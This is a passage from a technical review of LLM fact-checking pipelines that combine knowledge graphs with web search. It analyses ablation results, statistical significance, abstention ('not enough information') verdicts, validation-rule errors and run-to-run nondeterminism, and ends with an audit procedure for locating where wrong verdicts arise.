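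### What an abstention tells a reader

The label "not enough information" provides none of what professional fact-checkers say they need from an automated explanation. In research cited by Pavlíček and colleagues, they said an explanation should name the evidence behind the verdict, be something they can verify and replicate, and state what is uncertain or missing.

Abstaining can also affect what people believe. Other cited research found that an unsure answer from a language model affected how readers judged headlines. A separate study found that readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw none, and that the retrieved passages were a safer aid. A checker that abstains should therefore show the closest evidence it found along with the label.

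The right explanation depends on the reason for the abstention.

| Reason for the NEI verdict | What the checker should report |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant | The entities and queries it tried, and the date |
| A query timed out | The technical failure |
| The evidence covers only part of the claim | Which part is settled, and which is not |
| Sources conflict | Each version, with its source and date |
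| The judge read the claim strictly | The closest passage, and the detail it lacks |
| A validation rule overturned the judge's verdict | The original verdict and the rule |

A system that forces a verdict at its step limit should report that it did so. Otherwise, a guess made after the last search will look the same as a verdict based on a direct contradiction.

For the AIDAstella claim, suppose the graph names the builder but neither the graph nor the web search gives the builder's location. The checker could report that Meyer Werft built the ship and that it found no source for where the company is based. A reader who knows the shipyard could then finish the check, and anyone else would know what to look up.

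## Does combining a graph with the web give better verdicts than one source alone?

Checking a claim against both a knowledge graph and the web needs more queries and model calls than using one source. Kolli and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both tested whether the second source improves verdicts by running an ablation, which switches off one part of a system at a time and measures how the rest performs. In both tests, the best version used both sources. However, the gain over a good web-only checker is about one point on claims written from Wikipedia, and too small to distinguish from chance on claims from the news.

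### Graph, web and both on FEVER

Kolli and colleagues removed the FEVER claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI) and drew 1,000 of the remaining claims at random. They ran their graph-first cascade on these claims with the graph alone, the web alone, and both together.

| Evidence | Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (memory only) | GPT-4o mini | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
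| Graph only | GPT-4o mini | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Web only | GPT-4o mini | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Graph, then web | GPT-4o mini for both | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Graph, then web | DeBERTa for triples, GPT-4o mini for snippets | 0.883 | 0.853 | 0.859 |
| Graph, then web | GPT-4.1 mini for both | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.931 |

With GPT-4o mini as the judge throughout, adding the graph to web search raised F1 by 0.8 points. That is about one standard error, the typical amount by which a score shifts from one random sample of claims to another. If we treat F1 as a share of correct verdicts, the standard error for 1,000 claims is:

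√(0.917 × 0.083 / 1,000) ≈ 0.009

Both versions judged the same claims, which makes the comparison a little more sensitive. A gain of 0.8 points is roughly eight more correct verdicts, which would be statistically significant only if the two versions differed on about a dozen claims or fewer, such as ten that only the combination got right and two that only web search got right. Kolli and colleagues do not report how many claims the versions differed on, but the number is probably higher than that, since the two versions read different evidence for most claims.

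The graph's high precision also makes it look stronger than it was. If the graph decided about 77% of claims in this test, a gain of 0.8 points means the graph judge scored only about one point higher than the web judge on those claims (0.8 / 0.77). The claims that DBpedia covers were probably easy for web search too.

The graph's recall is low partly because every NEI verdict on the triples counted as a mistake. The web judge could not abstain, so it could still get some triples right by guessing.

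Adding the graph to web search helped or hurt depending on which model judged the triples. With DeBERTa judging the triples and GPT-4o mini judging the web snippets, F1 was 0.859, five points below GPT-4o mini with web search alone. DeBERTa's precision on triples was only 0.882, and the claims it misjudged never reached the web stage. When GPT-4o mini judged the triples first and DeBERTa judged the snippets, F1 was 0.927, compared with 0.895 for DeBERTa on snippets alone.

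The best score, 0.931, came from using GPT-4.1 mini in both stages. Kolli and colleagues did not test that model with a single source, so the graph's contribution to this score is unknown. When DeBERTa judged the snippets, replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-4.1 mini for the triples lowered F1 from 0.927 to 0.908.

The system reached 70.2% accuracy on the test with "not enough information" (NEI) claims, but there are no single-source figures for that test either, so it is unclear whether a second source helps the system identify claims it lacks the evidence to judge.

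### What each part of an agent adds

Gong and colleagues tested six versions of their agent, all based on GPT-4o, on four benchmarks. They used two verdicts and no NEI claims. The samples had 1,332 claims each for FEVER and HoVer, 465 for AVeriTeC and only 200 for LIAR-New. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, and the last row gives the estimated standard error of the full system's score.

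| Version | FEVER | HoVer | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 72.3 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Web only | 79.6 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Graph and web, fixed steps | 85.4 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| Graph only, tuned agent | 76.5 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| Graph and web, untuned agent | 89.1 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Full system (graph and web, tuned agent) | 91.9 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
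| *Gain of full system over web only* | *12.3* | *3.6* | *1.9* | *0.8* |
| *Approximate standard error* | *0.7* | *1.3* | *3.8* | *2.3* |

The full system beat web search alone on every benchmark, by 0.8 to 12.3 points. Besides the graph, it had tuned prompts and an agent that chooses its own steps, which the web-only version lacked. Gong and colleagues did not test a tuned agent that could search only the web, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the graph.

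The fairest test of the graph compares web search alone with the version that searches both the graph and the web in fixed steps, because neither has an agent. With the graph, scores were 5.8 points higher on FEVER, 0.4 higher on HoVer and 0.1 higher on LIAR-New, but 3.0 points lower on AVeriTeC. Only the FEVER gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. Li and colleagues found a similarly small gain on the hardest HoVer claims.

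The AVeriTeC loss is only slightly larger than the standard error, so it could be chance, but irrelevant triples could also have caused it. *ElementCheck* (2026), a study of fact-checking long texts with GPT-4o mini, found that a larger pool of evidence did not reliably improve verification and could distract the judge.

Web search helps more consistently than the graph. Adding it to the tuned graph agent raised balanced accuracy by 15.4 points on FEVER, 5.6 on HoVer, 5.1 on LIAR-New and 4.7 on AVeriTeC. If a developer can use only one source, these results favour the web on all four benchmarks.

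The small samples limit what the results on real-world claims can show. The standard error of balanced accuracy depends on the number of claims with each verdict, *n*₁ and *n*₂. If accuracy *p* is the same for both verdicts, the standard error is:

½ √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₁ + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₂ )

In the LIAR-New sample, 76% of claims are refuted, which leaves 48 supported claims. Classifying one more of these correctly raises balanced accuracy by about one point, so the full system's gain of 1.9 points amounts to two more correct verdicts on supported claims. On AVeriTeC, two more correct verdicts on supported claims would also account for the gain.

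### Two scores for the same system

Gong and colleagues report the full system's scores in both their main comparison with other systems and their ablation. The scores match on FEVER and AVeriTeC but differ on HoVer and LIAR-New. The last column gives the scores for FIRE, the search agent by Xie and colleagues, which uses no graph.

| Benchmark | Full system, main comparison | Full system, ablation | FIRE |
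|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 91.9 | 91.9 | 90.6 |
| HoVer | 72.8 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| LIAR-New | 81.3 | 70.8 | 72.8 |
| AVeriTeC | 73.2 | 73.2 | 72.8 |

The difference on LIAR-New is 10.5 points, equivalent to getting ten more of the 48 supported claims right. The system beats FIRE by 8.5 points with the higher score but loses by 2.0 with the lower one. On HoVer, its lead shrinks from 5.8 points to 2.8.

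Gong and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Their discussion of the main comparison repeats the higher scores, and their discussion of the ablation cites only the FEVER and AVeriTeC results. The higher scores could come from a separate run, a different sample or a copying error. Unless a correction shows otherwise, the lower scores are the right ones to compare with the other versions in the ablation, and the claimed lead over FIRE on LIAR-New is unreliable.

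The discrepancy also affects the headline result, an average of 74.3% over seven datasets against 68.9% for FIRE. Using the two lower scores reduces the average to 72.4% and the lead from 5.4 points to 3.5. Most of the remaining lead comes from two other datasets, SummEval (claims from summaries) and PubHealth (health claims). The system scored 69.8% on SummEval and 72.8% on PubHealth, compared with 58.2% and 64.1% for FIRE, and both systems had to find their own evidence. There is no ablation on either dataset to show whether the graph caused these large gaps.

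Results on SummEval also show that a knowledge graph and a search engine are poor substitutes for the document a claim is about. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could read the text each summary came from, reached 76.3% and 77.3%.

### Weak rivals

Other results on FEVER suggest that the web-only version in Gong and colleagues' ablation was unusually weak. It scored 79.6%, while FIRE, which also has no graph, scored 90.6%. Gong and colleagues' combined system scored 91.9%. The web-only version of the Kolli system had an F1 of 0.909 with GPT-4o mini, and the combined version had 0.917 with the same model and 0.931 with GPT-4.1 mini. The samples and measures differ slightly, but in these results good web-only checkers reach about 91 on FEVER and combined ones about 92. The 12-point gain in the ablation therefore probably comes more from the weak web-only baseline than from the graph.

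The scores for models without evidence raise a similar doubt. Gong and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 55.3% for GPT-4o on FEVER from memory, barely better than guessing. Kolli and colleagues report an F1 of 0.801 for the smaller GPT-4o mini on FEVER, also from memory and without NEI claims. The larger model should not do so much worse, so the prompts or the scoring probably differed. The full system's lead of almost 37 points over GPT-4o is therefore not a reliable measure of what retrieval adds.

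Kolli and colleagues compare their 93.1% accuracy on FEVER with 89.5% for a system that Lewis and colleagues published in 2020, long before GPT-4o mini existed. On FEVER 2.0, Kolli and colleagues' system reached 73.2%, about the same as the 73.3% that Yuan and Vlachos achieved in 2024 with a graph and no web search.

In *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested a version of GPT-4 without search on FEVER 2.0 claims, and its F1 was 84.7%. The Kolli cascade, with both sources, had an F1 of 78.3% on that benchmark. The two teams may have used different samples, and GPT-4 is a larger model than the cascade's GPT-4o mini. Still, a stronger model may give better verdicts without any evidence than a weaker one does with two sources.

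### Claims written from Wikipedia

The graph helped most on FEVER, the benchmark that suits it best. FEVER and DBpedia both draw on Wikipedia, so a triple and the reference verdict can come from the same article. Every FEVER claim also concerns something Wikipedia covers, which is the main condition for finding it in DBpedia. Wikidata, which Gong and colleagues use, shares some of this advantage.

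FactKG is an even more favorable test because its claims are built on DBpedia itself. Upadhyay and colleagues measured gains of 9 to 13 points on it. The Kolli cascade had an F1 of 0.774 on FactKG, but Kolli and colleagues published no single-source scores for that dataset.

Results were different for political claims in a 2024 study by Tian and colleagues. They paired a language model with a separate search agent and tested it on 588 statements from LIAR-New, with and without search. Search raised macro-F1 from 58.9% to 71.7% for a version of GPT-4, from 64.1% to 71.3% for Claude 3 Haiku, and from 59.3% to 64.7% for GPT-3.5. It made no clear difference for Vicuna, a small open model, possibly because Vicuna wrote poor queries.

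GPT-3.5 scored 49% to 50% when it searched a copy of Wikipedia instead of the web. It scored 60.3% with web search that excluded PolitiFact and 59.3% with no search, so searching Wikipedia seems to have lowered its score. A graph built largely from Wikipedia's fact boxes would probably contain even less of the information needed to check these statements.

On FEVER 2.0, by contrast, search left GPT-4's score almost unchanged (84.7% without it and 84.6% with it) and lowered GPT-3.5's from 75.9% to 71.0%. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's claims, which are simple facts from a single well-known site that was very likely in the models' training data. They found similar results on the original FEVER and two other datasets.

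On LIAR-New, search made the models' stated confidence a better guide to whether they were right, a benefit that accuracy does not measure. GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 9.0 points to 6.5.

Some of the gain on LIAR-New may come from leaked verdicts, because PolitiFact was the source the models used most. Blocking it lowered GPT-4's macro-F1 from 70.3% to 66.9% and left GPT-3.5's unchanged at 60.3%. The drop is within the error margins, and search still helped GPT-4 without PolitiFact. If the same held for Gong and colleagues' agent, leaked verdicts would explain only part of its score.

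### Verdicts from memory

If a model already knows the answer, an ablation cannot show which source it used. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They gave a model a claim and a set of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating the process four times. A model that depended on the evidence would switch to "not enough information" (NEI).

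GPT-4o mini first judged 87.2% of FEVER claims correctly. The published scores imply that it still gave the original correct label for about 39% of the claims after the first deletion and 19% after the fourth. These figures are upper limits on what came from memory, because some of the remaining sentences may also have settled the claim, especially after the first deletion. On three other sets of claims, about science, climate and COVID-19, the share after the fourth deletion was under 3%. Memory seems to help most on FEVER, where the gains in both ablations were also clearest.

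Fine-tuning on FEVER can make a model less responsive to missing evidence. Deng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on claims with their evidence. It reached 96.2% accuracy and kept 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion. Its training examples all included evidence, so it had not learned to abstain. When they added examples with the evidence removed and NEI as the right answer, accuracy was still 95.7%, but the model lost almost all of it after the deletion. Researchers could test a combined checker the same way, by deleting the cited triples, then the cited snippets, and recording which deletion changes the verdict.

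Testing on new claims is another way to avoid the problem. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) found in *VeriTaS* that models did worse on claims published after their training data ended. Their benchmark has 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations in 54 languages, and they plan to add more each quarter until at least the end of 2028. The benchmarks in both ablations are older than GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff of October 2023, so any of their claims could have been in its training data.

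Search can still help when a model's training data covers the period of the claims. The version of GPT-4 that gained 12.8 points from search on LIAR-New had training data that covered the dates of all the statements. A model's knowledge of political events seems to have enough gaps for evidence to help.

### Newer agents that search only text

Text-only systems keep improving, so a graph now has to add to a stronger baseline. DEFAME is an agent that plans searches, reads the results and records its findings before giving a verdict. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) gives DEFAME written instructions based on the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse. The resulting system, SkillCheck, uses no knowledge graph and loads the instructions it needs at each step, such as how to judge whether two sources are independent.

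The test covered 491 AVeriTeC claims with all four verdicts, and the agent searched the benchmark's own store of web articles.

| Model | DEFAME accuracy | SkillCheck accuracy | SkillCheck macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 74.2% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% | 47.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 66.9% | 69.1% | 46.7% |

The instructions raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.8 points, a statistically significant gain for every model except Qwen. Most of the gain came from using the instructions during the search. With them, GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o without them, at about 61% lower cost. Gong and colleagues' graph, agent and tuned prompts together added 0.8 points to web search on AVeriTeC, so improving how models search looks more promising for such claims.

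These scores are not directly comparable with the graph-and-web agent's 73.2%, which is balanced accuracy on two verdicts. SkillCheck chose among four verdicts, and its accuracy counts every claim equally. Its modest macro-F1 scores show that it did poorly on the rarer verdicts. Each accuracy score also has a 95% confidence interval of about four points either side, wide enough to hide gains as small as those the graph produced on real-world claims.

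A second source could improve verdicts. Chen and colleagues report that earlier agents were 54.2% to 72.8% accurate on fact-checking tasks when they retrieved their own evidence, and more than 81.6% accurate when given evidence chosen by annotators. To help, a graph would have to supply some of the evidence that the agents failed to retrieve. A direct test would run SkillCheck or a similar agent with and without access to Wikidata, using the same model, instructions and claims.

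### A graph that specialists maintain

Medicine suits graphs better because experts have spent decades recording its facts in structured form. Zhou and colleagues tested a graph-only checker on medical answers written by language models. Their graph, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), combines more than 200 medical vocabularies and has 3.4 million concepts and 23 million relationships.

GPT-4o first extracts the claims in an answer as triples, such as one that lists a dry cough as a symptom of the lung disease bronchiectasis. The system matches each triple's entities to UMLS and finds the shortest path between them. The claim's score depends on how closely the relations along the path resemble the one in the claim, with a penalty for paths through very general concepts. The score for the whole answer is the average of its claim scores and ranges from −1 to 1.

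For 16 questions, twenty UK clinicians rated answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and an official answer key. The system's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with their ratings, the highest of any automatic measure in the test. BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, had a correlation of 0.081. The test included at most 48 different answers, so the true correlation could be noticeably higher or lower.

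The system was less accurate at identifying individual mistakes. Clinicians marked the most serious error in each faulty answer, and the system's choices matched theirs with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. Its performance also fell when Zhou and colleagues deleted 20% of the graph's entities or added 20% random links. A medical graph with gaps and errors like those in Wikidata would therefore give much less reliable verdicts.

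The study did not test a web source, so it cannot show whether adding one would help, but it does identify where a search would be most useful, which is for claims about entities that have no match in UMLS. The system marks these claims as unverifiable and leaves them out of the score, so an answer about a new drug could score well based only on its familiar parts.

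## At which step do wrong verdicts arise?

An ablation compares final verdicts, so it can show that a second source helps but not where the remaining errors come from. Suppose a checker returns NEI (not enough information) for a true claim. The search may have missed the evidence, the ranking step may have dropped it, the judge may have misread it, or a rule applied after the judge may have replaced a correct verdict. All four errors produce the same label, but more searching can fix only the first.

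Pavlíček and colleagues separated these causes by saving the output of every step for 293 claims (100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC). For most claims, annotators had already marked the evidence that settles them. The researchers checked whether this evidence was in the collection, whether the search returned it, whether it reached the packet of up to eight passages, and what verdict followed. The system searches text, not Wikidata or DBpedia. One small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, controlled the searches and judged the claims.

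One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the annotated sentence, which says the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked the passage as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because the judge had marked no passage as supporting the claim, a validation rule changed the verdict to NEI. Retrieval and accuracy scores would show that the search succeeded and the final verdict was wrong, but not that the error arose in the judge's reply.

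### When one search finds everything

The first test used tiny collections built only from annotated evidence. FEVER had 46 passages, FEVER 2.0 had 52, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own one to ten questions and answers written by annotators. Almost any search would find the evidence, so most errors had to come from later steps.

The standard method was a single hybrid search. It merged results from BM25 with results from dense retrieval, which compares numerical representations of meaning, and a cross-encoder then ranked them. This delivered all the annotated evidence to the judge for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The researchers compared it with four ways of controlling a longer search:

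- The gate asks the model after each search whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, which fact is missing. It searches up to three times.
- The ledger starts by writing up to three questions about the claim, searches for each, and follows up on those that remain open.
- The dependency controller puts each answer into the next query. To check where the founder of Acme was born, it must first find the founder's name.
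- The tool agent chooses its own searches, up to six per claim, and decides which passages the judge will read.

| Method | FEVER accuracy | FEVER 2.0 accuracy | AVeriTeC accuracy | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 81.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 2.1–2.5 |
| Ledger | 81.0% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 4.4–4.6 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0% | 51.6% | 45.0% | 7.9–9.8 |
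| Tool agent | 80.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 4.3–7.2 |

None of the longer searches improved accuracy. With the gate and the ledger together, 22 verdicts switched between correct and incorrect, but in 21 of those cases the judge had received the same request as after a single search. The dependency controller did much worse, partly because the system counted a run as failed if any intermediate reply broke the required format. A stronger model might follow the format more reliably. The test cannot show whether longer searches are useful in general, because the first search had left almost nothing to find.

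### Wrong verdicts on complete evidence

The single search led to 78 wrong or failed verdicts. In 56 of them, the judge had received all the annotated evidence. Another 16 were on Wikipedia claims labelled NEI, which have no annotated evidence. Four were runs that did not finish, and in the last two the ranking step had dropped some evidence from the packet.

The most common error was returning NEI for a claim that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. This happened for 34 claims, 33 of which had complete evidence in the packet. The judge itself returned NEI for 15 of the 33. For the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which a validation rule changed to NEI.

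Many of the judge's abstentions came from applying a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. One claim described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a horror film, while the evidence described it as science fiction. The annotators labeled the claim refuted, but the judge abstained. Since a film can belong to two genres, the judge's answer fits the open-world assumption better. "Complete evidence" here means evidence the annotators considered sufficient, which does not always prove the label.

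The AVeriTeC abstentions are harder to defend. In four cases, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, but the judge abstained on the grounds that the passages did not address the event. Journalists often refute claims by tracing them to such sites, so a judge that rejects this evidence will miss many refutations. Four other claims needed an evaluation or a calculation, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage.

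Ten judges from eight model families also read identical evidence packets for all 293 claims. Each judge returned NEI for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted, and the 9B model did so least often. Of these 476 NEI verdicts in total, the judges chose 391 themselves and validation rules produced the other 85. The researchers did not check whether the packets contained complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

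*The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo, 2026) also found many errors after retrieval, although it defines the stages differently. The study tested a question-answering system that retrieves text through a graph. The correct answer appeared in the retrieved material for 77% to 91% of questions, but a 70-billion-parameter model answered only 35% to 78% correctly. The paper attributes 73% to 84% of errors to reasoning.

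That share may be too high, because the test only checks whether the answer appears in the text. For a question about which of two films came out first, the text can contain the right title without either release date.

### The cost of validation rules

After the judge replies, the system applies four rules. It changes any verdict that breaks one of them to NEI.

- Stance alignment requires at least one passage that the judge marked as agreeing with its verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
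- Coverage requires the judge to report that the evidence covers everything a supported claim asserts.
- Conflict declaration requires the conflicting-evidence verdict when passages point in opposite directions, and allows it only then.
- Attribution review is the second model call that checks who said what, and when, in claims with wording such as "said".

The table gives the results for the single search on the small collections. The coverage rule changed no verdicts in this test.

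| Rule | Verdicts changed to NEI | Correct before the change | Correct after the change | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The rules lowered the number of correct verdicts from 220 to 215. They made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims, but on AVeriTeC the number fell from 71 to 65. Switching the rules off would have restored the correct verdict on only ten of the 18 claims they overturned, because the judge had been wrong on the other eight.

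Attribution review did the most damage, partly because a list of words triggers it. It examined a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because the claim contained the word "declared", then rejected a correct refutation that was based on a passage reporting no confirmed cases on the date in question. It also examined "35% of revenue goes to states", a claim about Nigeria, because it treated the noun "states" as a verb of speech. Even for real attributions, it accepted only an explicit denial as a refutation, so evidence that a quotation came from a satirical site did not count.

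A separate study by Pavlíček and colleagues, in which several models propose and audit quotations, shows how a sensible rule can block a correct verdict. The claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three single judges refuted the claim. In one version of the procedure, the auditing model agreed that the figures refuted it, but the rule blocked the verdict because the claim did not name the period of the comparison. All six versions abstained on this claim.

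How many correct verdicts a rule removes also depends on the judge. In the test with ten judges, the three rules other than attribution review removed 57 correct verdicts and produced 22 correct abstentions. The rules improved results overall for two judges. One judge lost 15 correct verdicts, largely because it often reported low coverage for claims it had correctly marked as supported. A developer who changes the judge therefore needs to test the rules again.

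### Verdicts that contradict their own reasoning

The mistake in the Labor Day case occurred in five of the 18 overturned verdicts. Each time, the judge's reasoning and passage assessments pointed to "refuted", but the judge entered "supported". The stance rule detected the contradiction but could only return NEI. A verdict taken from the passage assessments would have matched the annotators' label in all five cases.

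This repair may not suit every model. Across the ten judges, 27 verdicts contradicted every passage the judge had assessed with confidence. The passage assessments gave the right label in all 14 cases from the Qwen models, but in only five of the 13 from other models. Asking the judge again may be safer than automatically trusting one part of its reply.

Writing the verdict before the reasoning may contribute to wrong verdicts. When replies in a later test ran out of space, the verdict was already at the start, which suggests that the judge commits to a label before it finishes its reasoning. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that must write their reasoning first, so the verdict mostly repeats a conclusion they have already written. Pavlíček and colleagues did not compare the two orders, so this explanation is untested.

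Closed models can also have this problem. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), GPT-5-mini rejected a correct assessment in its reasoning but then returned a verdict that accepted it. A test that scores only the label would miss the faulty reasoning, which would mislead a reader who relied on the explanation. The researchers did not measure how often this happens.

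### The same claims with full collections

The second test used the same claims, model and packet size but far larger collections, with 20.8 million passages for the Wikipedia claims and archived web pages totaling about 55 million passages for the AVeriTeC claims. With a single hybrid search, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on FEVER, from 74.2% to 57.0% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65.0% to 36.0% on AVeriTeC.

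On the Wikipedia benchmarks, almost all the loss was on claims labelled NEI.

| Correct verdicts | Small collection | Full Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted claims (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, NEI claims (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted claims (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, NEI claims (31) | 25 | 8 |

The small collections contained nothing about the subjects of 39 of the 65 NEI claims, so the judge could easily abstain. Full Wikipedia has pages on those subjects, and the judge usually treated related passages as decisive. Qiu and colleagues found the same weakness in a model trained on empty evidence. Some of the new verdicts may be justified, since the annotators could have missed evidence, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether they are.

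The next table covers the claims from all three benchmarks that have annotated evidence. It sorts the errors by where that evidence went missing.

| What happened to the evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not return all of it | 0 | 28 |
| The ranking step dropped some of it | 2 | 3 |
| The run failed | 4 | 2 |
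| All of it reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

The whole increase comes from AVeriTeC. For 60 of the 99 claims that cite web pages, the archive lacked at least one cited page, so no search could have found it. But accuracy also fell on the 39 claims whose cited pages were all present, from 26 correct verdicts to 13. The search delivered every cited page to the judge for only six of those 39 claims.

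The two columns measure different things for AVeriTeC. In the small collections, the evidence was answers written by annotators who knew the verdict. In the full archive, the judge read passages from the original pages, and the researchers counted a page as found if any passage from it reached the judge. In some of the 20 errors listed as having complete evidence, the judge may therefore not have seen the relevant paragraph.

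Longer searches did not recover the loss. The tool agent was four points more accurate than a single search on FEVER, 5.4 points less accurate on FEVER 2.0 and six points more accurate on AVeriTeC. All three differences were within the margin of error. The agent used 7.7 to 10.9 model calls per claim. On FEVER, it found complete evidence for 48 claims but passed it to the judge for only 43, while the single search passed complete evidence for 54.

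The researchers had used the 293 claims while developing the system, so they repeated part of the test on 714 Wikipedia claims that were new to them. On these, a single search was 55.7% accurate and the agent was 54.2% accurate. They did not run a similar follow-up for AVeriTeC, where the agent's lead was largest.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to search quality. On FEVER, BM25 with reranking returned complete evidence for 43 claims and the hybrid search for 54, yet BM25 was 66% accurate and the hybrid search 62%. The judge can reach a correct verdict from other passages or from memory, as it did in the tests with the decisive evidence removed.

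### Identical requests, different verdicts

Pavlíček and colleagues ran the single search twice on the small collections, with the same settings and no randomness in the choice of words. The judge received the same request in both runs for each of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 20. Seven verdicts went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, so the number of correct verdicts fell by only three. On the full collections, the judge changed its verdict on 32 of 292 identical requests. Accuracy rose by four points on FEVER and fell by about five on FEVER 2.0.

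The server's prompt cache is a likely cause. A server can store its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) explains that reuse can change the order in which the server adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the result. When two words are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

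In that study, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations when reuse was off. With reuse on, a 7-billion-parameter model took a different path from its uncached run in 37.4% of episodes at 16-bit precision and 82.5% at four-bit precision, which Pavlíček and colleagues used. However, the episodes were long tool-calling tasks, in which a small difference has many chances to grow, so the figures do not predict how often a fact-checker's verdict will change.

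Pavlíček and colleagues did not test the cache separately. When they kept one copy of the model loaded for a whole run, the gate and the single search gave one right and one wrong verdict on one of 248 identical requests, compared with five of 245 before. The gate then gained one to four points, far less than the drop from using the full collections.

The order of the passages also affects the verdict. In their separate study on fixed evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues compared one reading with a majority vote over five readings, each with the passages shuffled. The vote changed whether the verdict was correct for 8% of 300 claims and raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 196. Developers who compare two versions of a checker should therefore run each version several times, because they may otherwise credit a graph with a one-point gain that came from variation between runs on the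 server.

### Why the graph made no difference

The graph-assisted system followed links in its graph to find up to 30 passages, which it added to 40 from dense retrieval. A cross-encoder then chose the packet from the combined set. For all 293 claims, this packet was identical to the one the same cross-encoder chose from dense retrieval alone.

The small collections explain this result. A search that returns 40 passages from a collection of 46 or 52 leaves the graph little to add. An AVeriTeC claim has at most ten passages, so the search returns all of them. The researchers did not build a graph for the full collections, where it might have found passages that the other searches missed.

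The test is even further from a system that uses Wikidata, because the test's graph came from the same texts that the search covered and could not supply facts those texts lacked. A more useful test would count the claims for which Wikidata supplied evidence that a search of a full text collection missed.

### Auditing a combined pipeline

The same method works for a system that combines a graph with the web, but it needs more records. For example, the error categories that Gong and colleagues use do not show where the evidence was lost. The table lists the records needed at each step.

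| Step | What to log | What a mistake does to later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Entity linking | Each name, the entry chosen, the next-best entry, and names with no match | Every later step may receive facts about the wrong person or thing |
| Graph query | The query, the number of results, and any error | A timeout may look like a missing fact |
| Ranking of triples | All candidates with their scores, and the ones kept | The judge never reads the triple it needs |
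| Graph verdict | The full reply, and whether the search stopped | A wrong "supported" or "refuted" ends a cascade; a wrong NEI leads to a web search |
| Web search | The queries, page addresses and dates | A query built on a wrong fact looks for the wrong thing |
| Web filter | Rejected passages, with scores and reasons | The judge may see only one side |
| Conversion to triples | The source sentence beside each triple | A guess or an old fact may look certain and current |
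| Stopping decision | The reason for stopping, and whether a limit forced it | A guess may look like a finding |
| Final verdict | The exact request, full reply, model version and cache setting | Validation rules act on a faulty reply |
| Validation | The verdict before and after, and the rule applied | A correct verdict becomes NEI |

To locate an error, it is easiest to work backwards from the verdict. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a system that diagnoses failures in question answering, similarly looks for format errors before it considers reasoning and retrieval. For a fact-checker, the order could be:

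1. If a step failed or returned an unreadable reply, record a technical failure, not an NEI verdict.
2. If the verdict was right before validation, the rule is at fault.
3. If the packet contained all the reference evidence, the judge is at fault.
4. If the candidates contained it but the packet did not, the ranking or filtering step dropped it.
5. If the graph or the web collection contained it but the candidates did not, the linking or the query missed it.
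6. If neither source contained it, a better search would not have helped.

Finding the step that caused a wrong verdict requires reference evidence from both the knowledge graph and the web. This evidence should count as complete if the triples and passages settle the claim, either separately or together. Finer error labels can help with repairs. *R2VC* (2026) proposes separate categories for retrieving a page about someone with the same name, missing a hop, using outdated evidence and ranking useful evidence too low.

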